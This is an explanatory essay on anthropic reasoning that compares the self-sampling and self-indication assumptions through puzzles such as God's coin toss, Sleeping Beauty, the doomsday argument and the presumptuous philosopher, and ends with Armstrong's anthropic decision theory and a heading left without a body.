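# The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions in reasoning about AI and existential risk

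## Two rules for learning from your own existence

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are rival rules for what a person should conclude from the fact that she exists and lives in a particular place and time. Philosophers call this kind of inference anthropic reasoning. Given the same facts, the two rules can lead to very different conclusions, including about how long humanity is likely to survive and how often intelligent life arises in the universe.

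A rule is needed because observers can only find themselves where observers exist, which biases their evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, compares this to fishing with a coarse net. If small fish slip through the mesh, a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no sign that the pond lacks small ones. Similarly, anyone able to ask how easily intelligent life arises lives on a planet where it arose, or descends from people who did, however rare such planets are. Bostrom concludes that the existence of intelligent life on Earth does not favour the hypothesis that it arises easily on such planets over the hypothesis that it rarely does, provided that it would have arisen somewhere on either hypothesis. This sounds sensible, but it depends on rejecting SIA. Someone who follows SIA would count our existence as evidence that intelligent life arises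 easily, because a universe where it does holds more observers.

An observer, here, is a being able to ask what its own existence and position show about the world. The non-anthropic prior of a hypothesis is its probability before anyone uses that kind of evidence. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes it as the judgement of an outsider who lives in none of the worlds under consideration. The reference class is the set of observers from which you reason as if you were a random draw. The two rules are then:

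- **SSA:** reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class who actually exist.
- **SIA:** reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers, so that a hypothesis gains weight with the number of observers in your situation.

The "as if" matters. Bostrom is explicit that no physical lottery assigned people to their lives, and that SSA only fixes certain conditional probabilities.

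The two rules agree when the number of observers is known. Bostrom imagines a dungeon of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each, ninety of the cells painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. Under either rule, a prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. The rules can disagree when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true.

Both names come from Bostrom, but the meaning of "SIA" has shifted. Bostrom used it for an extra premise added to SSA, that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2006), likewise presents SIA as an optional addition to SSA. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the two premises together and reports that this is the more common usage. From here on, "SIA" has the combined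 meaning.

The formulas for the two rules differ by one term. Let P(w) be the non-anthropic prior of a world w, let R(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to your reference class, and let n(w) be the number of those observers who, for all you can tell, might be you.

SSA: weight of w = P(w) × n(w) / R(w)

SIA: weight of w = P(w) × n(w)

Dividing each world's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its probability. SSA multiplies a world's prior by the *share* of the reference class that is in your situation, while SIA multiplies it by the *number* of observers in your situation. Bostrom's two premises combine to give the SIA formula. The extra premise multiplies the prior by the number of observers, R(w), SSA multiplies the result by n(w) / R(w), and the two R(w) terms cancel.

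### God's coin toss

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the cosmologist Ken Olum (2000) works through a case from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, and on tails a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room and cannot see or talk to the others. You know all this, and you are in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads before you see your room number? How confident should you be after you learn that the number is 10 or lower?

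| | Before seeing the number | After learning it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA weight of heads | 1/2 × 10/10 = 0.5 | 1/2 × 10/10 = 0.5 |
| SSA weight of tails | 1/2 × 1,000/1,000 = 0.5 | 1/2 × 10/1,000 = 0.005 |
| **SSA credence in heads** | **50%** | **about 99%** |
| SIA weight of heads | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 |
| SIA weight of tails | 1/2 × 1,000 = 500 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 |
| **SIA credence in heads** | **about 1%** | **50%** |

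Each rule is moderate at one stage and extreme at the other. A follower of SIA is almost certain of tails merely because she exists. A follower of SSA draws nothing from her existence, but a low room number makes her almost certain of heads. (The doomsday argument has the same shape, with a person's place in the order of human births standing in for the room number.)

Nobody who updates by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way can stay at 50% throughout. If the coin lands heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it lands tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that your room number is 10 or lower therefore multiplies the odds on heads by a hundred under either rule. Bostrom makes the same point about a smaller case without arithmetic. Some possible findings would prove tails (here, a room number above 10), so failing to find them has to count for heads. The rules disagree only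 about the starting odds on heads, which are 1 to 1 under SSA and 1 to 100 under SIA.

Olum defends the SIA starting point with two versions of the experiment in which he expects no disagreement. In the first, an experimenter draws her subjects at random from a huge waiting pool, ten on heads and a thousand on tails. Each person in the pool is a hundred times likelier to be called on tails, so someone who is called should be about 99% sure of tails, then return to 50% when she sees a low room number. In the second, the experimenter promises one person in advance that she will take part however the coin falls. Taking part gives that person no evidence about the coin, so a low number should leave her about 99% sure of heads. Olum thinks God's coin toss resembles the random draw, because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way. A promise could cover at most ten people, since only ten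 take part on heads, and on tails the other 990 would be there without one.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks her own existence was guaranteed, but a defender of SSA need not think that. She can reject the comparison because people whom God never creates do not exist anywhere, waiting to be chosen. Olum himself says the disagreement is over whether merely possible people should count equally with actual ones in the calculation.

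He has another argument that does not depend on the waiting room. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number N, which you know. As N shrinks towards zero, the SIA credence in heads shrinks smoothly with it. The SSA credence stays at one half down to N = 1, then drops to zero at N = 0. This jump is odd but perhaps tolerable, since at N = 0 heads would leave nobody to ask the question.

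Bostrom, by contrast, objects to SIA. Suppose one outcome creates a single observer and the other creates a million, and the crowded outcome had a prior probability of only one in a thousand. Under SIA, an observer who doesn't know which outcome occurred should still be about 99.9% sure that it was the crowded one. Yet everything she sees and knows is consistent with her being the only observer, which was by far the likelier outcome beforehand. Bostrom finds it weird to call her irrational for doubting that the crowded outcome occurred.

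### Sleeping Beauty

The same split appears in the field's most widely discussed puzzle, which concerns one person at different times. In Armstrong's version, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. They have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, she goes back to sleep on Monday night and never wakes again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole arrangement. The puzzle is what she should believe about the coin and the day when she wakes.

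"Halfers" answer that heads has probability 1/2. They reason that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind about the coin. She divides the remaining 1/2 for tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. This is the SSA result when the reference class is her awakenings in the experiment. "Thirders" answer 1/3, which is the SIA result. Beauty cannot tell apart three possible awakenings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails), and each has a non-anthropic probability of 1/2, so she assigns 1/3 to each.

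| Beauty's credence on waking | Halfer (SSA) | Thirder (SIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday and heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday and tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday and tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The bottom row corresponds to the low room number in God's coin toss. Many people feel that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Armstrong points out that these intuitions are incompatible under the standard rule for updating. The problem for halfers is clearest in Bostrom's version, where the experimenters toss the coin only after Monday's awakening. A halfer who learns that it is Monday must then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. The problem for thirders is that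 their credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although nothing has happened that they did not fully expect.

Running the experiment many times does not settle what credence Beauty should have in heads. The coin lands heads in half of the runs and at a third of the awakenings, and the disagreement is about which frequency her credence should match. Neither credence alone determines how she should bet, because that also depends on how she values her other awakenings.

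### The reference class and observer-moments

To use SSA, you must decide who belongs in the reference class, and that decision can change the answer. Olum changes God's coin toss so that the first ten rooms hold humans either way, and on tails chimpanzees fill the other 990. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Your SSA credence in heads is about 99% if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, because you would then be an unusual member of it on tails, and 50% if they don't. Olum objects that you would need to settle how clever chimpanzees are before you could judge the coin, even though you already know that you are not a chimpanzee. Under SIA the credence is 50% in either case, because there are ten observers in your situation however the coin fell.

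Bostrom accepts that SSA has this feature and tries to say where the boundary lies. Rocks are clearly outside it, since nobody could be unsure whether she is a rock. The hard cases include Neanderthals, people with severe brain damage, people who know nothing of the experiment, and superintelligent computers. Where the boundary lies makes no difference as long as the total number of observers is the same on every hypothesis. If polar bears occupied ten of the blue cells in the dungeon, a prisoner would put her chance of being in a blue cell at 80/90 whether or not she counted bears as observers, because she knows she is not a bear.

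SIA avoids the problem because R(w) cancels. Armstrong adds that the class must include every state the observer could be in. For Beauty, those are both possible Monday awakenings and the Tuesday one. A class that left out Tuesday would miscount n(w), but enlarging the class further does not change the probabilities.

In the later chapters of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom extends SSA by replacing whole observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. Under the resulting rule, the strong self-sampling assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class. This rule covers uncertainty about what time it is as well as about who you are. Bostrom's simplest example is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At any moment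 he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. Moments can be any length, as long as they are all the same length. A long life contains more moments than a short one, so it carries more weight in the draw. Bostrom also suggests measuring moments by the amount of experience in them, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per hour.

In Sleeping Beauty, SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only awakenings indistinguishable from Beauty's present one, her credence in heads is 1/2. If it contains all her waking periods, it includes three on heads: Sunday, Monday morning and Monday afternoon, when the experimenters have told her the day. Tails adds Tuesday. One period in three then matches her present situation on heads, and two in four do on tails, so her credence in heads falls to 2/5. If the class also includes many people outside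 the experiment, her credence approaches 1/3, the SIA answer. Calling SSA the "halfer" view is therefore accurate only when the class is narrow.

Observer-moments also allow one person to use different reference classes at different times, and Bostrom uses this freedom to avoid the forced choice in cases like God's coin toss. He imagines a machine that tosses a coin and creates one black-bearded man if it lands tails, or a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man if it lands heads. Each man spends an hour in the dark, unable to see his beard, and then an hour in the light with a mirror. If all the moments share one class, a man who sees a black beard should put heads at 1/3, because moments like his make up a quarter of the total on heads and half of it on tails. If the moments of seeing a black beard instead form their own class, every member of that class sees a black beard however the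 coin fell. The sight is then no evidence about the coin, and the man's credence in heads stays at 1/2, as it was in the dark.

The earlier argument seemed to prove that nobody could be at 50% both times. Bostrom replies that it applies only to someone who gains information without losing any. The man in the light has learned a fact about his beard, but he has lost the information that his present moment is in the dark. That loss can matter if the two moments belong to different classes, and the reply depends on classifying them that way. Bostrom suspects that the choice of classes will remain partly subjective despite any argument, just as reasonable people can begin from different priors.

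## The doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher

The doomsday argument applies SSA to the whole human race and concludes that early extinction is more probable than the known dangers alone would suggest. Its only extra evidence is a person's birth rank, her place in the order of all humans ever born. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Estimates of the number of humans born so far range from about 60 billion to a little over 100 billion, and the choice among them doesn't matter here.

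The argument has four steps:

1. Estimate from ordinary evidence (asteroids, wars and so on) how many humans there will ever be. Olum simplifies this to two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose the smaller total has a non-anthropic prior of 5%.
2. Reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. This is SSA with humanity as the reference class.
3. If the total is N, each birth rank up to N has probability 1/N. Your own rank is therefore a thousand times likelier on the smaller total than on the larger one.
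4. Update by Bayes' theorem.

A prior of 5% on the smaller total means odds of 1 to 19. Learning one's birth rank multiplies those odds by 1,000, giving 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. Someone who gave the smaller total a prior of 0.1% would end at about 50%. The calculation uses no new facts about asteroids or wars after step 1.

The argument also works when more than two totals are possible. In *The Noonday Argument* (2021), the astronomer Brian Lacki applies it to a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. The final total then has about a one in ten chance of exceeding ten times the number of people born so far, and about a one in a hundred chance of exceeding a hundred times that number.

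Step 2 is the easiest to attack. Neal imagines archaeologists finding that 100 billion more people lived in ancient China than anyone had supposed. Everyone alive today would then have a higher birth rank, the smaller total would have to rise to include the extra people, and the odds that humanity will colonise the galaxy would roughly double. It is hard to see why the population of ancient China should affect those odds. The argument also depends on whether the reference class includes aliens. If it includes many civilisations, and you know how long civilisations tend to last, SSA gives you reason to expect that you belong to one of the long-lived ones, where most observers are. This cancels the doomsday shift. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on creatures too far away ever to affect us. These cases make the argument look arbitrary, but a stubborn defender can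 choose one reference class and keep to it.

SIA removes the shift whatever the class. Only one person has your birth rank on either hypothesis, so in the SIA formula n(w) is 1 for both totals and the prior stands. Taking the calculation in two stages shows where the factor of a thousand goes:

| | Odds on the smaller total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-anthropic prior | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| SSA, given your birth rank | 1,000 to 19 | about 98% |
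| SIA, before you consider your birth rank | 1 to 19,000 | about 0.005% |
| SIA, given your birth rank | 1 to 19 | 5% |

Under SIA, your existence multiplies the weight of each hypothesis about the total number of humans by that total, N, and your birth rank divides it by N again. Dennis Dieks first made this argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. Olum also tried to answer the objections to SIA itself. Because of the cancellation, a birth rank adds nothing to the ordinary evidence about humanity's future. This doesn't mean that humanity is safe, and SIA has gloomy implications of its own once we account for the apparent absence of aliens.

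Lacki objects to the third row of the table on the grounds that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, then drops to even odds on learning what year it is. A defender of SIA can reply that nobody has to go through these two stages, because everyone always knows roughly when she lives, and the stages are only a way of doing the calculation. In cosmology, however, people really are in the position the third row describes. They do not know where they come in the order of all observers in the universe, so nothing cancels the factor of N.

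### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns the weight it gives to hypotheses with more observers. In his thought experiment, set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates with equal priors. Both describe a finite universe, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother because, as SIA implies, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier to be true.

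In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), a reply to Olum, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković extend the story by having the physicists offer the philosopher a bet. He will win a thousand dollars if the experiment favours the populous theory and pay ten thousand if it does not. He loses. The chance that the experiment misled everyone is one in a million, so his odds in favour of the populous theory fall from a trillion to one to a million to one. He is still 99.9999% sure that the theory is true, and he takes the same bet again. A second independent result of the same strength would only bring him down to 50%.

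The story is a little unfair to the philosopher because it has him lose the first bet, which would almost never happen if SIA is right. Still, physicists do not normally think that the number of observers a theory predicts should outweigh a million-to-one experimental result.

The case also requires the extra observers to be in the philosopher's own situation, so that for all he knows he could be any of them, a condition the usual telling leaves out. Suppose instead that Earth is at the centre of the universe on both theories, that everyone elsewhere can tell they are not at the centre, and that the theories differ only in how many of these other observers there are. Then n(w) is the same on both theories, and a follower of SIA waits for the experiment. But a follower of SSA who includes the distant observers in her reference class already favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one,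 because people on Earth make up a far smaller share of that class on the populous theory.

Leslie had pressed a similar objection with a real astronomical theory. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow band around the centre of the galaxy, and that the Sun lies inside it. Suppose the band holds a tenth of the places where planets could otherwise form, and that before we count observers, the theory is as probable as a rival on which planets form everywhere. Finding the Sun in the band multiplies the odds on Marochnik's theory by ten under either rule. Under SSA the odds rise from even to 10 to 1 in favour. Under SIA they start at 10 to 1 against, because the theory implies fewer observers, and rise only to even. A theory whose risky prediction came true therefore ends up no more probable than a rival that made no such prediction. Olum admits that this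 is counterintuitive but accepts it, since both theories put the same number of observers where we are. Marochnik's theory seems a fairer test of SIA than the presumptuous philosopher, because the numbers are modest and astronomers could meet such a case in ordinary work.

Olum also accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories have equal prior probabilities, but perhaps they shouldn't. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he offers ten million. Your trust in him must therefore shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Olum suggests that the prior probability of a cosmological theory might likewise shrink as the universe it describes gets larger, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

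Bostrom and Ćirković have good answers to this. Scientists who prefer simple theories want few independent assumptions, and have never objected to large amounts of matter. Cosmologists readily accept enormous or infinite universes. A penalty on size also has no effect when two theories agree about the universe's size but differ in how densely observers populate it. Olum could instead penalise the number of observers, N, but then the doomsday argument returns. The prior is divided by N for the penalty, multiplied by N for SIA and divided by N again for the birth rank, which raises the 5% back to 98%. Their own solution is Bostrom's proposal that a person's reference class can change as her information changes, which they say leaves the doomsday argument inconclusive.

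### Lazy Adam

The other defence of SIA is that its rivals are at least as presumptuous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued this about SSA using mirror-image cases, like the one with Earth at the centre. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines archaeologists finding strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans, all much like us, once lived. A philosopher who follows SSA would say that the evidence must be wrong, because we would then be surprisingly late. Lacki makes the same complaint using aliens. If astronomers discovered a society that spanned a galaxy, a consistent believer in the doomsday argument would sooner suspect a worldwide hoax than accept the discovery.

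Both rules can therefore produce extreme confidence, but they may differ in what they make people confident about, and here SSA looks worse. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) describes an Adam who is tired of hunting. He and Eve are the only people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam then rests, because SSA makes him confident that a deer will come.

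Suppose that such a deer would ordinarily turn up one time in a thousand, and that the child would bring the human total to two billion instead of two. Adam is a billion times more likely to find himself at the start of the human race if the total is two. If he follows SSA with all humans in his reference class, the odds on the deer go from 999 to 1 against to about a million to one in favour. SIA also favours the larger total by a factor of a billion, which cancels this shift, so the chance of the deer stays at one in a thousand.

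Bostrom has defended Adam's reasoning. He argues that Adam's resolve does not cause the deer to come, and that sound methods will sometimes mislead people in very unusual positions. Adelstein answers that Adam should not be confident in the first place, whether or not he turns out to be right. Ćirković suggested that Adam should instead expect his plan to fall through somehow, much as a time traveller should expect to fail if he tries to kill his own grandfather. Adelstein replies with the example of a machine that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If the world faces few other threats and would otherwise have a vast future, the most likely way for humanity to stay small is for the machine to produce a 47, so a follower of SSA should expect that number. This conclusion is hard to believe, and Ćirković's suggestion does not avoid it.

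Adelstein then argues that every alternative to SIA leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Adam doesn't yet know who he is, and thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human's line brings the total to ten billion people. He then learns that he is the first human. This was certain if there is only ever one person and very unlikely otherwise, so it is strong evidence for the small total. God now tells him that he will have billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million, but learning that he is first favours the small total by ten billion to one, so Adam ends up nearly ten thousand to one confident of twenty heads. He can avoid this only if he initially favoured the larger total in proportion to its number of people, as SIA requires.

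The argument applies to anyone who updates in the ordinary way, as most people do. Bostrom can escape it by putting Adam's moments before and after the voice into different reference classes, as he did to escape the forced choice in God's coin toss. Adelstein thinks that leaving the credence unchanged breaks the rules of probability. Bostrom's point about lost information rebuts that objection, but it provides no independent reason to change the reference class when the voice speaks.

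SIA also has awkward implications about chance, though mostly about past events. Suppose the universe would fill with people only if the dealer in a poker game a century ago dealt many royal flushes in a row. Adelstein agrees that a follower of SIA should believe the flushes were dealt, and compares this to believing in any unlikely event that explains present evidence. The comparison is fair to a point, but SIA avoids similar implications about the future only because people born later can tell that they came later. If a machine filled sealed rooms with exact copies of Adam whenever a deer appeared, everyone in a sealed room who followed SIA would be convinced of the deer's appearance.

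Adelstein also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA, so nobody should hold trillion-to-one odds because of it. This makes the philosopher less foolish, but it requires him to have some doubt about SIA.

### When the expected number of observers is infinite

Under SIA, the sum of all the weights is the expected number of observers in your situation. If that number is infinite, dividing the weights by it no longer gives usable probabilities. A single infinite world with any positive prior reduces every finite world to probability zero. Bostrom (1998) drew this conclusion on an email list, and Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, objects that a follower of SIA has ruled out all finite cosmologies before looking at any evidence. If two theories both imply infinitely many observers like you, their relative weight is infinity divided by infinity, so SIA gives no answer.

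SIA can also fail to give probabilities when every possible world is finite. Suppose there are 2 observers like you with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each world's weight, its prior probability times the number n(w) of observers like you, is exactly 1, so the weights have an infinite sum and can't be normalized. Knowing your exact birth rank would solve this problem, because n(w) would then be 1 in every world large enough to include you. SIA therefore still cancels the doomsday argument, but the problem remains in cosmology.

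Adelstein welcomes the infinite result, arguing that SIA gives strong reason to think that every possible person exists. Some philosophers believe this on other grounds, such as David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are equally real. But Adelstein also says that if everyone exists, SIA can no longer be used to predict what share of people live in any region. This is a serious loss, because SIA was attractive for its definite answers. SSA has a related problem inside an infinite world, where a share of the reference class can also be infinity divided by infinity, but it does not exclude finite worlds in advance.

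### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes dropping both rules. In his full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you update on the fact that *someone* has all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but ignore the fact that this person is you. Suppose a world contains n people who might have had your memories, each with a tiny probability ε of having them. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is very nearly nε when nε is small. This reproduces SIA's factor of n without any reference class. The doomsday argument fails as before, because your memories include your birth rank and a longer future adds nobody else who could have that rank.

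To test such reasoning, Neal adds imaginary companions. Sleeping Beauty's companion is a Prince who wakes on both days however the coin lands, with his memory of Monday erased. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails but only 50% likely to be if it landed heads. Beauty has the same evidence, but she would disagree with him if she counted only her own awakenings and answered 1/2. This disagreement is a strong argument against narrow reference classes.

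FNC still faces the presumptuous philosopher problem. Neal thinks the philosopher is right when two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in the density of observers, and that no clear conclusion follows when they differ in size. A bigger problem is that FNC fails for very large universes. The larger the universe, the closer the probability that someone has your memories gets to 1. Because it can't exceed 1, FNC never favours an infinite universe infinitely strongly. But once the probability is close to 1 under every theory, your memory of an experiment is no longer evidence for one theory over another. Neal sets such universes aside. He roughly estimates that a universe would have to be about 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can observe to contain a duplicate of you. FNC can therefore handle universes far larger than the part we can observe, but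 not an infinite one, and Bostrom and Ćirković think most cosmologists probably believe the universe is infinite.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) tries to keep Neal's full use of memory without his tolerance for the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Under its method, full indexical conditioning (FIC), a reasoner named Alice updates on two things together: that someone with her exact memories exists, and that she is the one "selected" from all the observers there are. In a universe with M observers, each with a small probability ε of having those memories, the first has a probability of about εM and the second 1/M. The product is ε whenever there is at least one observer. Two theories that both make some observers nearly certain therefore get equal support, so the philosopher has no reason to favor the one with more observers before the experiment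 is done.

They contrast this with Alice's position under FNC. Suppose she has spent her whole life in a prison cell, and her prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Using FNC, she could conclude from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that this chance is above one in a thousand. She learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce somebody if she uses FIC instead.

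FIC's drawback is that it leads to the doomsday argument. Alice's memories include her birth rank, so the probability that she exists is the same for every total large enough to include her, and the selection term of 1/N remains. With Olum's two totals, the probability of the smaller one again rises from 5% to 98%. For the same reason, Lazy Adam should expect his deer. Brewer and colleagues accept the 1/N factor and call it relatively modest, so that strong evidence of other kinds could outweigh it. But a factor of a thousand is not very modest, and it would be far larger for a galactic future. They also accept other odd results, such as that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the populations of countries could be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. They reply that any statistical method misleads people who happen to have unusual data, much as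 Bostrom said about Adam.

Brewer and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that the choice of reference class doesn't matter, provided the class is large enough for the question. If Alice is Welsh, her evidence favours a higher Welsh share of whatever population she compares herself with. This still holds if she widens that population from Wales and the United States to the United Kingdom and North America, although the formula seems to change. The Welsh share of the wider population is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, and Alice's evidence supports higher values of both. On this view, widening the class raises further questions but doesn't change the answers to the original ones. They offer this as an intuitive argument and leave the formal theory for later work.

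It works when Alice's beliefs about the different shares are independent of each other. They note in an appendix that dependence between these beliefs adds an extra term, which can decide the result of the doomsday argument. If the reference class includes a hundred quadrillion animals that have already lived and died, its total is almost the same whether there will be 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Alice's selection is then almost equally probable either way, so her credence that there will be 200 billion stays at about 5%. Her credence rises to 98% if the class includes only humans.

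## Choosing an action without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong proposes asking which action is right instead of which of the disputed probabilities are right. A person's bets usually reveal her probabilities, so answering one question usually answers the other. But when several copies of her face the same bet, her bets alone don't reveal her probabilities, because her choice also depends on whether she takes account of what the copies do.

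Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent evaluating an act should count what it indicates about the choices of her identical copies. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only what her act causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she counts everything her act is evidence for, including what her copies do.

Suppose that whenever Sleeping Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She gets the offer once on heads and twice on tails, and she answers the same way each time because she can't tell the awakenings apart. She wants the largest total gain across all her awakenings. If she follows SIA, she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3. If she also follows CDT, she considers only the coupon in front of her and will pay up to £2/3. If she instead follows SSA and EDT, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 but counts two coupons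 on tails. At a price of £x, her expected gain in pounds is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1 − 3x/2, so she buys at the same prices as a follower of SIA and CDT, even though they assign different probabilities to tails.

| Highest price for the coupon | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | £0.67 | £0.80 |

Armstrong says that SSA with EDT "generally" matches SIA with CDT, but there are exceptions. *CDT EDT UDT*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, describes one in which a forgetful driver passes two exits that look alike. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should keep driving. But suppose he expects to take any exit he comes to. Then he must be at the first one, and if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Under CDT, he therefore has no reason to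 change his plan, whereas under EDT he treats both choices as one and drives on.

The usual argument for having subjective probabilities is that people without consistent ones will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that guarantees a loss. Armstrong argues that we cannot use Dutch books to choose between SSA and SIA unless we also know how much the copies care about one another. He also distrusts intuition here, since our ancestors never had to deal with duplication or amnesia drugs. His own method relies on things that both sides accept: the non-anthropic probabilities, the agent's values, and the fact that identical copies make the same decision.

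### Five kinds of agent

On Sunday, Beauty can work out the most she would want her later selves to pay. If she adds up their gains, the limit is £2/3, as calculated above. If she averages them, tails is worth 1 − x rather than 2(1 − x), so her expected gain is 1/2 − x and the limit is £1/2.

Armstrong uses three principles to get from such plans to what people should do when they wake:

- **Anthropic diachronic consistency:** an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Sunday's Beauty can therefore bind both of her later selves, but Monday's Beauty can't bind Tuesday's.
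- **Irrelevant outside details:** if identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide the same way however the situation came about. This covers Bostrom's "incubator" version, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, so nobody was there on Sunday to make a plan.
- **Irrelevant inside details:** if two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination is worth the same to each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

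Only selfish agents need the third principle, because each selfish copy wants the money for herself. It is also the easiest principle to reject. A follower of CDT could object that it treats the copies' decisions as one decision, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would all want everyone to follow the principle, but wanting others to follow a rule does not by itself give an agent a reason to follow it.

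With these principles he sorts agents into five kinds:

| Agent | What she cares about | Acts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | A cause, whoever advances it | SIA-like | £2/3 |
| Total utilitarian | The sum of everyone's wellbeing | SIA-like | £2/3 |
| Average utilitarian | The average wellbeing | SSA-like | £1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | Herself, defined by her mind | SSA-like | £1/2 |
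| Physically selfish | Herself, defined by her body | SIA-like | £2/3 |

The two selfish agents value differently a world that contains an exact copy of them but not their own body. The incubator creates only Beauty with probability 1/4, only Snow White with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. If Beauty is physically selfish, she gives no weight to the world with only Snow White in it. Her expected gain is −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, which reaches zero at £2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she identifies with whoever exists on heads, so she counts both of the worlds with one person. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, and the most she will pay is £1/2.

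The price a selfish person will pay depends on which kind of selfishness they have, which is awkward because few selfish people have ever considered this. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. The average utilitarian's price also changes if she cares about people outside the experiment. If there are Ω of them, she will pay up to 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds, which is 50p when there are none, about 65p when there are ten, and almost £2/3 when there are millions. SSA's answers similarly approach SIA's as the reference class grows. Armstrong has in effect turned the reference-class problem into the question of whose welfare to average, which average utilitarians already had to answer.

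### Agents who are not identical

The principles apply only to exact copies. To cover other agents, Armstrong defines a *linking* between two agents as a restriction on the combinations of decisions they could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads the agents to decisions that make it true. Two identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so, but if they believe they will decide differently, they will reason from that belief in the same way and still decide alike, so the belief is false.

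An agent following anthropic decision theory (ADT) accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises her expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds.

Suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value the coupon at an extra 5p. The two are no longer identical, but they can safely believe that they will decide alike at any price below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices, a Beauty who held that belief would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't, so the two could decide differently. Since they can't treat their decisions as linked in that range, neither buys.

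Agents who aren't identical may have several self-confirming linkings to choose from, and they have to negotiate if they prefer different ones. Armstrong admits that ADT is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains, and he doesn't offer one. He also leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain. Neither gap affects Sleeping Beauty, since identical copies can't expect to profit at each other's expense. But real people are never exact copies, so ADT is still incomplete for most practical purposes.

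### The two puzzles as bets

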